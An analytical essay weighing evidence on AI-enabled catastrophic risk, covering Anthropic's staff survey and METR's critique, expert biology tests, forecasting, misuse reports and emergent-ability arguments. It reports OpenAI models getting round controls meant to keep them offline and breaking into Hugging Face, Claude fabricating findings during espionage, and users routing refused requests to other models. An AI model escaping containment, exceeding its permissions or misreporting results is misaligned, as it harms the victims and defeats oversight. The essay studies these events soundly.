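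Anthropic argued that asking people how a model affects their real work might eventually be more accurate than a fixed set of tasks. Its earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this time it included people who use the model less, though it admitted that they also know less about it. Staff pointed out weaknesses that the tests had missed. The model was poor at finding simple solutions, changing its plans when it learned something new, and keeping track of a large body of code. Anthropic called its conclusion "more tenuous than for any previous model". As a precaution, it published the kind of risk report that its policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

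Part of Anthropic's later risk report relied on this survey, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the survey provides little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its most serious objection is that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 would have chosen this answer whether they thought the chance was 1% or 40%, and at 40% the company could hardly say it had ruled the ability out.

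METR also thought the wording might push people towards low answers. The survey's introduction described it as a main input for ruling the threshold in or out, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's own trials of how AI affects programmers had made it doubt that people judge such effects accurately, especially when they have to imagine how much better tools could improve a model. Although the staff got prompt feedback on what Opus 4.6 could do that week, they had none on what three months of work on its scaffold might add. Large gains from such work were plausible, because the experimental scaffold had more than doubled the model's best result in the speed test.

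Anthropic also followed up only with the five respondents whose answers implied danger. Some of the 11 who answered "unlikely" may have misunderstood the question too, perhaps by imagining a harder threshold. METR considered this one-sided follow-up a minor problem and had no reason to think that anyone had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But it found that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short, and it objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected the company to correct this.

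The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had made some of the same criticisms in *Claude Opus 4.6* when the model came out. He argued that 50% was the wrong figure to ask about, because anyone who saw a 10% chance that the model had crossed the threshold had not ruled it out. He wondered how many people would have had to say yes to change Anthropic's decision. The company had set no number in advance, and said only that if a model had crossed the threshold, it would expect many yes answers across most of its teams. Mowshowitz also suspected that the follow-up conversations might have reminded staff how important it was not to say yes. He quoted Peter Barnett, who called Anthropic's reliance on the survey "crazy" and thought it went against the spirit of the company's original policy.

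The survey's value as evidence depends on how often it would detect the ability in a model that had it. Mowshowitz doubted that the first model to cross the threshold would get many answers above 50%. Suppose there was a 20% chance before the survey that Opus 4.6 had crossed it. If a model that had crossed the threshold would still get no yes answers half the time, the survey lowers that chance to 11%. If such a model would get none nine times out of ten, the chance falls only to 18%. The small sample adds uncertainty. Even if the 16 had been chosen at random and all had clearly said no, as many as 17% of the company's technical staff might have said yes.

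Despite these criticisms, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had been right to release it. METR relied on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating an important area of research. (Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review, but the published criticism suggests that it didn't use that power to protect itself.) Anthropic needed a judgement before release, when much of this evidence did not exist, and the one it got was probably right but poorly supported.

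The staff also estimated how much the model increased their own productivity. The median answer was 100%, or a doubling of output, and the range was 30% to 700%. In August, after releasing stronger models, Anthropic said it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to the financial news feed Webull. Individual output and research speed can differ, since a researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. But the gap is a reason not to treat people's estimates of their own productivity as measurements of how fast a company's research is moving.

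### What experts notice that tests miss

Anthropic's biology tests of Opus 4.6 show why test scores alone are not enough either. The model scored 60% on a set of questions about creative biology, while biologists with doctorates had scored 14% on some of the same questions. Anthropic also had over a dozen specialists question the model about each stage of developing a biological threat, to see whether it could act as an expert in specialised areas of biology and so meaningfully help an attacker. Their judgement of its creativity was less favourable than the scores alone might suggest. They found it useful for summarising research and producing many ideas quickly, but not consistently able to produce new insights. It was overconfident, cited papers that didn't exist and was bad at telling promising ideas from implausible ones.

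How much the model would help an attacker depends partly on whether that attacker can catch these mistakes. The specialists' opinions also depend on how they used the model, so they could miss abilities that better elicitation would reveal. Their judgement is most useful when they describe specific failures, because testers can then check whether a different prompt or a newer model avoids them.

Experienced readers can also notice when results don't fit together. In a trial where people wrote virology plans, those with Opus 4.6 averaged 0.52, while those with the older Opus 4.5 had averaged 0.61. Mowshowitz found it suspicious that scores on the more dangerous tests hadn't risen when the model had improved at harmless biology. The lower score may be due to time, since the Opus 4.6 group had three days and the Opus 4.5 group had four. Testers could check this by giving both groups the same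 amount of time.

### Writing down a judgement so that it can be wrong

Many expert predictions about AI are too vague to check. *AI and Biological Risk* makes an unusually specific one, that by late 2025 AI models would be able to support novices in acquiring and deploying biological weapons. That date has passed, but people could still argue about whether the forecast was right, because the answer depends on what "support" means. The novices in Active Site's study got little measurable benefit from models in mid-2025, but AI companies could no longer rule out that their models would help such people.

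A forecast about a specific trial avoids the problem. In their second round, the institute's forecasters predicted that in a repeat of Active Site's trial with 2026 models, 7% of the novices with models would complete the core tasks, and that 11% would do so in 2030. Anyone who thinks models are improving faster can give a higher number. METR similarly advised Anthropic to let staff give any percentage, or at least to offer them an answer such as "less than 1%". It also recommended using neutral wording and asking more people.

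Anyone can score forecasts once enough of them have come true or failed. A common method squares the difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose two experts consider ten tasks that models can't yet do. One gives models a 2% chance of managing each task within a year, and the other gives them a 20% chance. If models manage none of the tasks, the first expert's average score is 0.0004 and the second's is 0.04. If models manage one, the scores are almost equal, at 0.096 and 0.100. If they manage two, the second expert does better, with 0.16 against 0.19. Ten tasks are too few to show reliably who is the better forecaster, but a company that asked its staff about fifty tasks before every release would soon have some idea which of them to take seriously when they say a model can't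 do something.

Experts should also write down their reasons before they see each other's answers. In 2025, an expert might have predicted that novices would fail at Active Site's tasks because they couldn't keep cells alive. That expert would have been right about the failure but wrong about the reason, since more than half of each group managed cell culture. A score based only on the final result would count the prediction as correct, and the expert might go on assuming that cell culture would stop the next group of novices too.

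## What has happened in use, and what the absence of catastrophe shows

Sceptics' simplest argument, which needs no tests or forecasts, is that nobody has reported a catastrophic attack that AI made possible. Hundreds of millions of people have used ChatGPT or one of its rivals since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

This is still true, as far as the public record shows. Transformer notes that AI-enabled biological attacks have not happened yet. In the Irish Times article of September 2026, Jason Hausenloy describes "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident" as something that might happen within a year. Governments may have stopped plots without announcing it, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) points out that a deliberate release of some viruses would look much like a natural outbreak. But an attack that killed thousands of people would probably have left some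 public trace.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, expects this to continue. It predicts that terrorists will adopt commercial and open-source AI tools as they become available, and that the result will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

### Four quiet years

How much we can learn from the absence of catastrophic attacks depends on how often they would have happened without AI. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. He said that most people are busy and don't want to do it.

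Suppose that before AI, catastrophic attacks would have averaged one every 50 years. If attacks happen independently at a steady rate of r per year, the chance of none in t years is e^(−rt). The table gives this chance for four years, roughly the time since ChatGPT's release, and for six months, roughly the time from the announcement of Mythos Preview to early October 2026.

| Effect of AI on the rate of attacks | Chance of four quiet years | Chance of six quiet months |
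|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 99% |
| Doubles it | 85% | 98% |
| Raises it tenfold | 45% | 90% |
| Raises it a hundredfold | 0.03% | 37% |

Someone who initially thought AI was equally likely to have no effect on the risk of catastrophe or to raise it tenfold should, after four years without a catastrophe, put the chance of no effect at 67%. If the alternative were a doubling, that figure would be only 52%. The four years are strong evidence against a hundredfold increase that began in 2022, so anyone who expected the first chatbots to make catastrophes common was wrong. But the models of 2022 were much weaker than today's, and six months without a catastrophe would hardly change anyone's estimate of how the newest models have affected the risk.

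Models could greatly help attackers for years before a catastrophe happened. If one capable group makes a serious attempt every five years on average, and AI raises its chance of success from 5% to 50%, there is still about a two in three chance that four years would pass without a catastrophe.

Preparation time delays the evidence further. If a biological attack takes two years to prepare, someone who started with a model released in spring 2026 would not be ready until 2028. Attacks on computers can be much faster. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals were stealing a company's data in bulk within hours of first getting into its systems. The lack of a catastrophic cyberattack is therefore more informative than the lack of a catastrophic biological attack. But criminals mostly want money and spies want secrets, so many of the people with the necessary skills have little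 reason to cause mass destruction.

Years without a catastrophe don't support people who expect one either. They can say that the attack is still in preparation, but if they say so every year, no number of years without one would count as evidence against their view. A single attack involving AI wouldn't settle the question, because attackers use AI for the same ordinary purposes as everyone else. According to the German broadcaster DW, a 16-year-old who stabbed classmates at a school in Finland in May 2025 had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help, but the attacker could have stabbed them without it.

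Smaller and failed attacks are more common than catastrophes, so there are more of them to study. A case may show that a model can do something dangerous, that someone tried to cause harm with it, or that harm resulted.

### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes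 reviewing the results.

If people did only 10–20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because the operators had to check all of Claude's findings. Claude often exaggerated them and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have login details that didn't work. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The group also relied mostly on standard open-source tools, so the case is better evidence that Claude saved skilled people work than that it let them do something new.

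Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for most of this. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* criticises the company for publishing no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as the addresses of the attacking computers. Without these, other organisations could not check whether the same group had attacked them. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the case shows ability, attempt and harm, though the harm was the theft of information.

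Anthropic's September 2026 report does include indicators for some cases. Anthropic says the way of working it described in 2025 has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. One case is a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Microsoft had described the same method of theft and malware delivery in July, which supports part of this account.

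The report also describes a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group built a working weapon.

### Five biology cases

The same report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could also support weapons development. Anthropic calls them working scientists and writes that "we do not assert that they intended harm".

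Two cases involved research into making viruses more dangerous, which scientists may do to prepare for natural outbreaks. In the first, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for work at a military research institute. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform's developers then set it up to send other companies' models the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

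In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu over several weeks. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited this work to two of its weakest models. The company estimates that those models provided mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis.

In the third case, a customer of another reseller took about an hour with Claude Opus 5 to draft a grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system. The remaining two cases concerned venoms and toxins and had largely medical aims. The filters hardly interfered with these three cases. Anthropic had designed the filters to stop novices from recreating known weapons, and these were new research projects by trained scientists.

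These cases show that scientists want the models' help with risky research and will go to some trouble to get it. They are only limited evidence of ability, because drafting a grant application is very different from making a virus. They don't show an attempted attack or any harm, and Anthropic says they are not evidence that Claude-assisted biological threats are imminent. In a separate review of 30 days of use by institutions linked to hostile states, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

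Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries to protect the people involved. It shared findings from the first case with governments and other AI companies, but press reports such as Bettelheim and Owens's rely on Anthropic's account.

### Boko Haram's AI units

The best evidence of terrorists using chatbots comes from outside the companies. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises her study, published in July 2026. Former members said both of the group's main factions had set up units to put commanders' questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other models. They also said foreign jihadists had trained selected commanders to use the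 models and get round refusals.

The former members described using AI to improve explosives, repair weapons, plan attacks and work out what had gone wrong in them. One recalled an attack in which 60 of 200 fighters died, and said the group had learned from AI that sending 20 sometimes makes more sense.

If these accounts are accurate, they show attempts to cause harm and probably some additional harm. But Juelich did not measure how much AI helped, and does not claim that it enabled otherwise impossible attacks. AI's contribution is hard to isolate because the foreign trainers' networks had long passed on weapons skills and battlefield tactics. Her evidence is testimony, which the AI companies could partly check against their records. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) notes that she acknowledges the study's limitations.

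Most of the interviews took place in 2023 and 2024, and ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, so they were mostly describing models far weaker than today's. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* quotes the study's finding that the group's use of AI "remains conventional", although some members had considered weapons that could kill many people. So far this fits CSIS's prediction of cumulative change. The study also shows that a group with the motive for mass killing already has people whose job is to find out what each new model can do for it.

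### A break-in that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during tests of their cyberattack skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. About 700 agents worked together through an unauthorised message board, according to a headline in The Irish Times.

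Outsiders have examined this incident more closely than the others. By late July, OpenAI was working with advisers including the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They write that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions beyond those they note.

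Their review was narrow, however. It focused mainly on how the agents had behaved, and the reviewers depended on OpenAI for access. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research gives the period as 26 June to 13 July.

The models broke into a real company's systems and caused some harm, though no person was attempting an attack. This makes the incident stronger evidence of ability than a simulation. However, the models were running with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weaker evidence about what a criminal could do with a released model. OpenAI also claims in its technical report that its product safeguards would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

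In June 2026, no OpenAI model was known to have broken into another company on its own. Within a few weeks one had, so the earlier lack of known cases did not show that no model could.

### What developers can't see

A developer sees only what people do with its own models, as Anthropic acknowledged in its espionage report. Attackers increasingly use several models at once. One Chinese weapons researcher in the September report ran a privately hosted model alongside Claude. The Yemeni group had built a set of simulation tools that would keep working without Claude. A company also can't see how people use a model once it has published the weights, as with gpt-oss.

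Developers also miss some of what happens on their own services. In another analysis, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. If it catches 80% of such accounts, there were 1,040 in total, but if it catches 8%, there were 10,400. The accounts it catches may also differ from the ones it misses. Anthropic points out that people who openly state a harmful aim are probably not very sophisticated, while more skilled users can make each request look innocent.

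Because of these gaps, threat reports probably undercount misuse, but they can also exaggerate it. Anthropic says it chose notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. It usually can't see what happens after a conversation ends, so it may know that someone asked for help with a weapon but not whether they built it. A company that sells AI for cyber defence also has some interest in publicising AI attacks. The number of published cases is therefore a poor guide to how common misuse is or how much damage it does.

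Safeguards also make it harder to infer from past misuse what models can't do. The September report covers misuse of Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one of its cases, which involved copying a model's abilities, concerned the stronger Fable or Mythos models. That may be because Anthropic restricts access to some of the stronger models and blocks many dangerous requests to the rest, rather than because they are no use to attackers. The bird flu researcher could use only weak models, so that case doesn't show how much an unrestricted strong one would have helped.

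Sceptics can fairly reply that people have been able to download capable models and remove their safeguards for years, and no catastrophe has followed from that either. Safeguards can't explain the lack of attacks with those models. But the downloadable models have generally been weaker than the best ones, and the calculation about quiet years applies to them too.

### Defences and the time they need

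Good defences can also prevent attacks. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that we can't judge the risk of misuse from the model alone. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reliably show whether the email is for marketing or for fraud. They therefore think the most useful defences are outside the model, in email filters, secure browsers and other protections that people have developed over decades against human attackers. Defenders can also use AI, for example to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them.

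The same reasoning applies to biology, where suppliers can refuse to make dangerous DNA whether the customer's plan came from a chatbot or a textbook. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey thought that strict screening of DNA orders and better safeguards on models would together remove most of the risk that AI added.

Sceptics can explain the absence of catastrophe better with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about defences than by saying that models are incapable. A model may be able to do great harm in a test but very little against a well-defended target. But if defences have prevented catastrophe, the past few years are a guide to the future only as long as those defences keep up with AI's capabilities.

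The usual reply is that defences need time to adapt, and attackers may move faster. Jihadist trainers were teaching Boko Haram commanders to use chatbots in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. The Russian espionage group used AI to monitor whether security products detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware automatically when they did. Anthropic says that, at least in theory, capable attackers can now get past such detection faster than defenders can update it. Nearly all the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unfixed when Anthropic announced the model. In biology, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman told The Irish Times that scientists and policymakers were "unprepared".

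How much this matters depends on how quickly defenders can act and how much of a head start they get. Suppose defenders repair half of the remaining vulnerable computers every month. If attackers get a new model at the same time as defenders, all the computers are still vulnerable. If defenders get it six months earlier, fewer than 2% are. But if repairing half takes two years, as it might for old industrial equipment, the same head start leaves 84% vulnerable. Restricting a new model for a few months can therefore help a lot where defenders move fast, but much less where they have to replace machinery, pass laws or develop vaccines.

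## The argument from unknown emergent properties

The evidence so far mostly concerns abilities that somebody thought to test, forecast or look for in records of misuse. People who distrust reassuring results often reply that they worry more about abilities nobody has thought of, because large models have surprised their developers before. They argue that a model that fails every dangerous task testers set might still help with a catastrophic attack in some other way, and so might its successor.

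People make this argument in three strengths, often without saying which they mean. The weak form needs only a possibility:

1. A model, or its successor, could have a dangerous ability that nobody knows about.
2. No set of tests can exclude every such ability.
3. So nobody should be confident that AI cannot enable a catastrophic attack.

The middle form relies on a track record:

1. Models have several times gained abilities that nobody trained them for or expected.
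2. Developers still build models in broadly the same way, with more computing power and better methods.
3. So there is a real chance of more unexpected abilities, some of which may be dangerous.

The strong form makes a prediction:

1. Unexpected abilities are appearing more and more often.
2. The abilities that an attack requires are among those likely to appear next.
3. Scarce materials, lack of skill and good defences will not stop attackers from using them.
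4. So some model will probably enable a catastrophic attack soon.

The weak form usually appears as a remark within a longer argument. Barnett and Thiergart come close to it when they write that testers can look only for abilities they think of, and that models may develop some that testers had considered implausible. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that it is hard to predict whether safeguards will protect people against "unknown unknowns".

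Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, has defended the middle form in more detail. He wrote in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021) that emergence means AI systems can change quickly, and developed the idea in a blog series, *More Is Different for AI*. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) calls this the "unexpected capabilities problem". *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) adds that developers could unintentionally produce a model skilled at cyber attacks or weapons design.

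Steinhardt also supplies the first premise of the strong form, since he expects trends in AI to break more and more often, but he doesn't predict an attack. Hausenloy's "Mythos moment for AI and Bio" and Amodei's 2023 warning to the Senate are closer to the strong form's conclusion. But Amodei reached his conclusion by extending a trend, which is almost the opposite of arguing from the unknown.

### What a bare possibility supports

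Both premises of the weak form are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. We are confident of many things we cannot prove, such as the extinction of the dodo. A possible event may have a probability of one in two or one in a trillion. Anyone who thinks a sceptic's 97% confidence is too high has to suggest a better figure and give a reason for it.

The same reasoning would count against every new technology. Public libraries, search engines and home chemistry sets might also have helped a murderer in a way nobody had foreseen. The reasoning can also be used to argue for the next model, which could have an unknown ability to spot epidemics early or stop cyber attacks. Without further evidence, we can't say whether a harmful or a helpful unknown ability is more likely.

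No test could count against the weak form either, because a model might succeed at the next dangerous task however many it has already failed. Someone who would hold the same view whatever the tests showed can't claim that the tests support it.

Some people try to settle the matter by assigning the burden of proof. Sceptics say that whoever alleges a danger should prove it, while their opponents say that whoever releases a product should show that it is safe. Societies use both rules. A prosecutor has to prove guilt, but a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe enough before selling it. Developers who write safety cases accept the second rule. But even a drug company only has to meet a standard, such as trials of a certain size. If it had to rule out every conceivable side effect, it could never sell a medicine. The weak form therefore still fails if developers have the burden of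 proof. Sceptics also still need evidence when they claim that AI can't do something.

### High stakes and Pascal's mugger

The best defense of the weak form is that small probabilities matter when many lives are at stake. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths amounts to 100 expected deaths, which would justify spending a good deal on prevention. But a 1 in 10 billion chance amounts to 0.0001 expected deaths, which would justify almost no spending. When the stakes are high, we should care about smaller probabilities, but we still need some idea of how small they are.

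*Pascal's Mugging*, a short 2009 dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, shows what goes wrong without one. It develops an idea from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a huge reward tomorrow. Whenever Pascal objects that the mugger is almost certainly lying, the mugger promises more. If Pascal decides only by multiplying each reward by its probability, a large enough promise will make him give up the wallet.

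Someone who says "you can't rule it out", gives no probability and then talks about millions of deaths is arguing rather like Pascal's mugger. But many warnings about AI are different. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey thought that a certain advance in AI would raise the annual risk of an epidemic killing over 100,000 people from 0.3% to 1.5%. That is at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year. The experts may be wrong, but their estimate is worth taking seriously even without astronomical stakes, and others can dispute it with evidence.

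It also matters whether anyone can describe how the danger would arise. Ord and colleagues dismissed the fear that dropping a pencil might end the world, because nobody can suggest a mechanism. The mechanism for cyber attacks is known, because the general coding skill that developers want also helps attackers, as Mythos Preview showed. In a case between these two, Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model also trained on genetic data might notice biological threats that people miss. Their suggestion is a reason to test such models, but it is not evidence that any of them can do this.

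According to The Decoder, OpenAI's framework treats an ability as relevant to serious risk only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. The plausibility requirement excludes dangers that are merely conceivable. The measurability requirement can also exclude real dangers, because nobody can measure an ability that nobody has thought of. OpenAI partly makes up for this by keeping a separate list of less understood dangers and developing new tests for them.

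### Precaution and its costs

The precautionary principle is a common way to set policy under uncertainty. In the version that governments adopted at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Under stronger versions, people should avoid any activity until someone has shown it to be safe.

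The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the stronger versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because every option carries risks. If a government bans a drug to avoid side effects, some patients may die without it, so the principle forbids the ban as well as the drug. He thinks people miss this because they focus on one vivid danger. Similarly, a company that withholds an AI model because of unknown abilities may delay a vaccine, or leave browser flaws for criminals to find.

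Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. They don't say which mistake is worse.

Sunstein accepted a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people also weigh the downsides of precaution. Part of the weak form of the argument survives under this principle. The mere possibility that a model has unknown abilities is a poor reason to ban it, but may justify spending a little money to look for them. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) recommends that large research groups scan models for many abilities that nobody has yet observed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for cheap ways to infer that a model has rare or suppressed abilities that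 are hard to bring out in a laboratory.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* also suggests hiding a known function in a model to see whether testers can find it, which would help them estimate their detection rate. If researchers planted 20 harmless abilities and the testers found 15, the rate for planted abilities would be about 75%. Natural abilities might be harder to find, but if a team missed most of the planted ones, its failure to find a dangerous ability would be little reassurance that the model had none.

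### Which surprises to count

Some evidence supports the middle form of the argument. *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives examples of more resources leading to a different kind of AI. Around 1995, cheap storage made it practical for programs to learn from large collections of data. Around 2015, faster computers made large neural networks practical. In 2020, GPT-3 could do new tasks when given a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had explicitly trained it to do this.

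The fourth example, from 2021, is grokking, in which a model suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. On some artificial mathematics problems, networks answered every training question correctly after 1,000 training steps but got almost every new question wrong. They began to improve on new questions only after about 100,000 steps, and answered nearly all of them correctly by a million.

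The gaps between these examples are about 20 years, 5 years and 1 year, and Steinhardt concludes that trends will break more and more often. But minor events are easier to remember when they are recent. Grokking in small networks is a much smaller event than the arrival of machine learning, and a list made in 2050 might leave it out. Steinhardt admits in a footnote that his list probably suffers from selection bias and recency effects, but he predicts that a carefully chosen list would still support him and offers to bet on it.

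Because four AI examples are so few, Steinhardt looks at other sciences in an *Appendix*. A fruit fly's eye, which is close to the simplest that can make out objects, has 16,000 cells, and a few cells could not form an eye at all. Hunter-gatherer bands were too small to support architects. He finds such cases everywhere in biology, which he considers the science most like machine learning, and says they changed his mind roughly as much as the four AI examples did.

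These cases show that greater size can produce new abilities, but not how often it does, because Steinhardt doesn't count the cases where it didn't. Many of the changes were also gradual. He uses "emergence" for any difference in kind that comes from a difference in amount, and reserves "phase transition" for sharp changes. A government worried about having no warning should care mainly about sharp changes, or about gradual ones that nobody is measuring. Steinhardt also argues that findings in biology and physics often still hold after such changes, and he is optimistic that the same will be true of machine learning.

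To get a probability from a track record, we have to choose a reference class, meaning the set of past cases that we treat as similar to the present one. One simple method is Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened s times in n opportunities, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

Suppose eight generations of models have all failed to cross a particular dangerous threshold. Laplace's rule of succession gives a 10% chance that the next one will cross it. If we instead count crossings of any dangerous threshold, and two of the eight generations made one, the chance that the next generation will too is 30%. If we compare AI with 98 earlier technologies, none of which let a small group kill millions of people, the chance is 1%. All three calculations are correct, so the disagreement is about which past cases resemble the next model.

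Recent frontier models and closely related abilities seem the best comparison, because the same causes apply. But there are few such cases, and nobody has kept a proper record of the tests that earlier models failed and new models still failed. Comparing AI with all other technologies gives more cases, but it includes technologies as unlike AI as bicycles.

### How memory distorts the count

Surprises are also more interesting to report than correct forecasts. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI has consistently surprised experts for over a decade, and they give many examples. In 2021, Steinhardt asked professional forecasters what the best model would score by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition problems. They predicted 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, they predicted 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%.

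Forecasters guessed too low again the next year, and experts did even worse. But the MATH and MMLU results were roughly what Steinhardt had expected. In his own forecast, the MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile, so he had thought a higher score slightly more likely than a lower one. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile.

In all of Grey and Segerie's examples, AI did better than people expected. A fair count would also include cases in which it did worse, such as its failure so far to replace truck drivers and the disappointing results of Active Site's trial.

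Another problem is that most of these surprises were about when an ability would arrive. Researchers already knew that models might learn to solve competition problems, and had built a test to find out when. An ability that arrives earlier than expected can be dangerous, but it isn't an unknown ability. Better examples for the middle form of the argument are GPT-3's ability to learn from prompts and the role-playing game whose players got the model to discuss any topic. *Frontier AI Regulation* notes that users have often got more out of models than their developers expected.

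Counting from memory can also give too low a number. People can't count abilities that nobody has noticed, and a company that privately finds a dangerous one may not publish it. We can't tell from published examples which bias is larger.

The middle form therefore justifies assigning some probability to surprises, but most unexpected abilities are harmless. If a new generation of models brings ten unexpected abilities, and each has a 1% chance of being dangerous, there is about a 10% chance that at least one is. If each has a 0.1% chance, the total is about 1%. We know very little about how many unexpected abilities will appear or how likely each is to be dangerous. Even a dangerous ability may not enable an attack if the attacker can't complete the other stages.

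### What "soon" would need

The strong form of the argument needs evidence for each of its premises. To show that surprises are becoming more frequent, researchers would have to count them by a rule chosen in advance. To show that a dangerous ability is close, testers could score the steps of the task separately. Trials with people and studies of defences could test the third premise. Defenders of the argument would also need a reason to think that progress will continue. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will slow or level off by 2030, but also plausible that it will continue or speed up dramatically.

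Some of this evidence exists for cyber attacks, such as the preliminary findings about Astra in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Nobody has published comparable evidence that novices can now do the laboratory work for a biological attack.

But as this evidence accumulates, the argument depends less on unknowns. Someone who expects a dangerous cyber model because scores have doubled every few months is extending a measured trend. If abilities were truly unpredictable, we would have no grounds for expecting a dangerous one soon rather than in 30 years. Steinhardt's reasoning has the same tension, because he calls extrapolation self-defeating on the grounds that trends keep breaking, yet he predicts more breaks by extrapolating from past ones.

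### A tested model and an unbuilt one

All three forms of the argument conflate the two meanings of "nobody knows", one about existing models and the other about future ones. We can learn more about an existing model through better elicitation, broader searches and monitoring after release. The Singapore Consensus says that people often discover unexpected abilities only after a system is in use, so months of wide use without such a discovery are also some evidence that the system lacks them.

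*Frontier AI Regulation* points out that users can also improve a model after its release.

We have only indirect evidence about models that don't exist yet. We would learn little about the model after next from many more tests of today's model, unless those tests measured how fast a capability was improving.

A simple formula combines the two kinds of unknown. Let c be our confidence that no existing model can do some dangerous task, and q the chance that each new generation crosses the threshold, given that none has crossed it before. The chance that no model has crossed it after n more generations is

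c × (1 − q)ⁿ.

With illustrative values of 97% for c and 10% for q, the probability that models are still incapable after four more generations is 0.97 × 0.9⁴, or about 64%. Someone can therefore be nearly sure that today's models are incapable and still see a more than one in three chance that a model will be capable four generations later.

| Chance of crossing per generation | After 1 generation | After 2 | After 4 | After 8 |
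|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 95% | 93% | 90% |
| 5% | 92% | 88% | 79% | 64% |
| 10% | 87% | 79% | 64% | 42% |
| 20% | 78% | 62% | 40% | 16% |

Perfect tests of today's models would raise c from 97% to 100%, which would raise the figure after four generations only from 64% to 66%. Lowering q from 10% to 5% instead would raise it from 64% to 79%. People who cite tests of a current model to argue about AI's future are therefore arguing about c, which matters less than q.

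An estimate of q has to specify a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold for novel weapons if it could replace one of the world's few leading specialists on a well-funded team trying to develop a new weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. The chance of crossing could be very different for the two thresholds.

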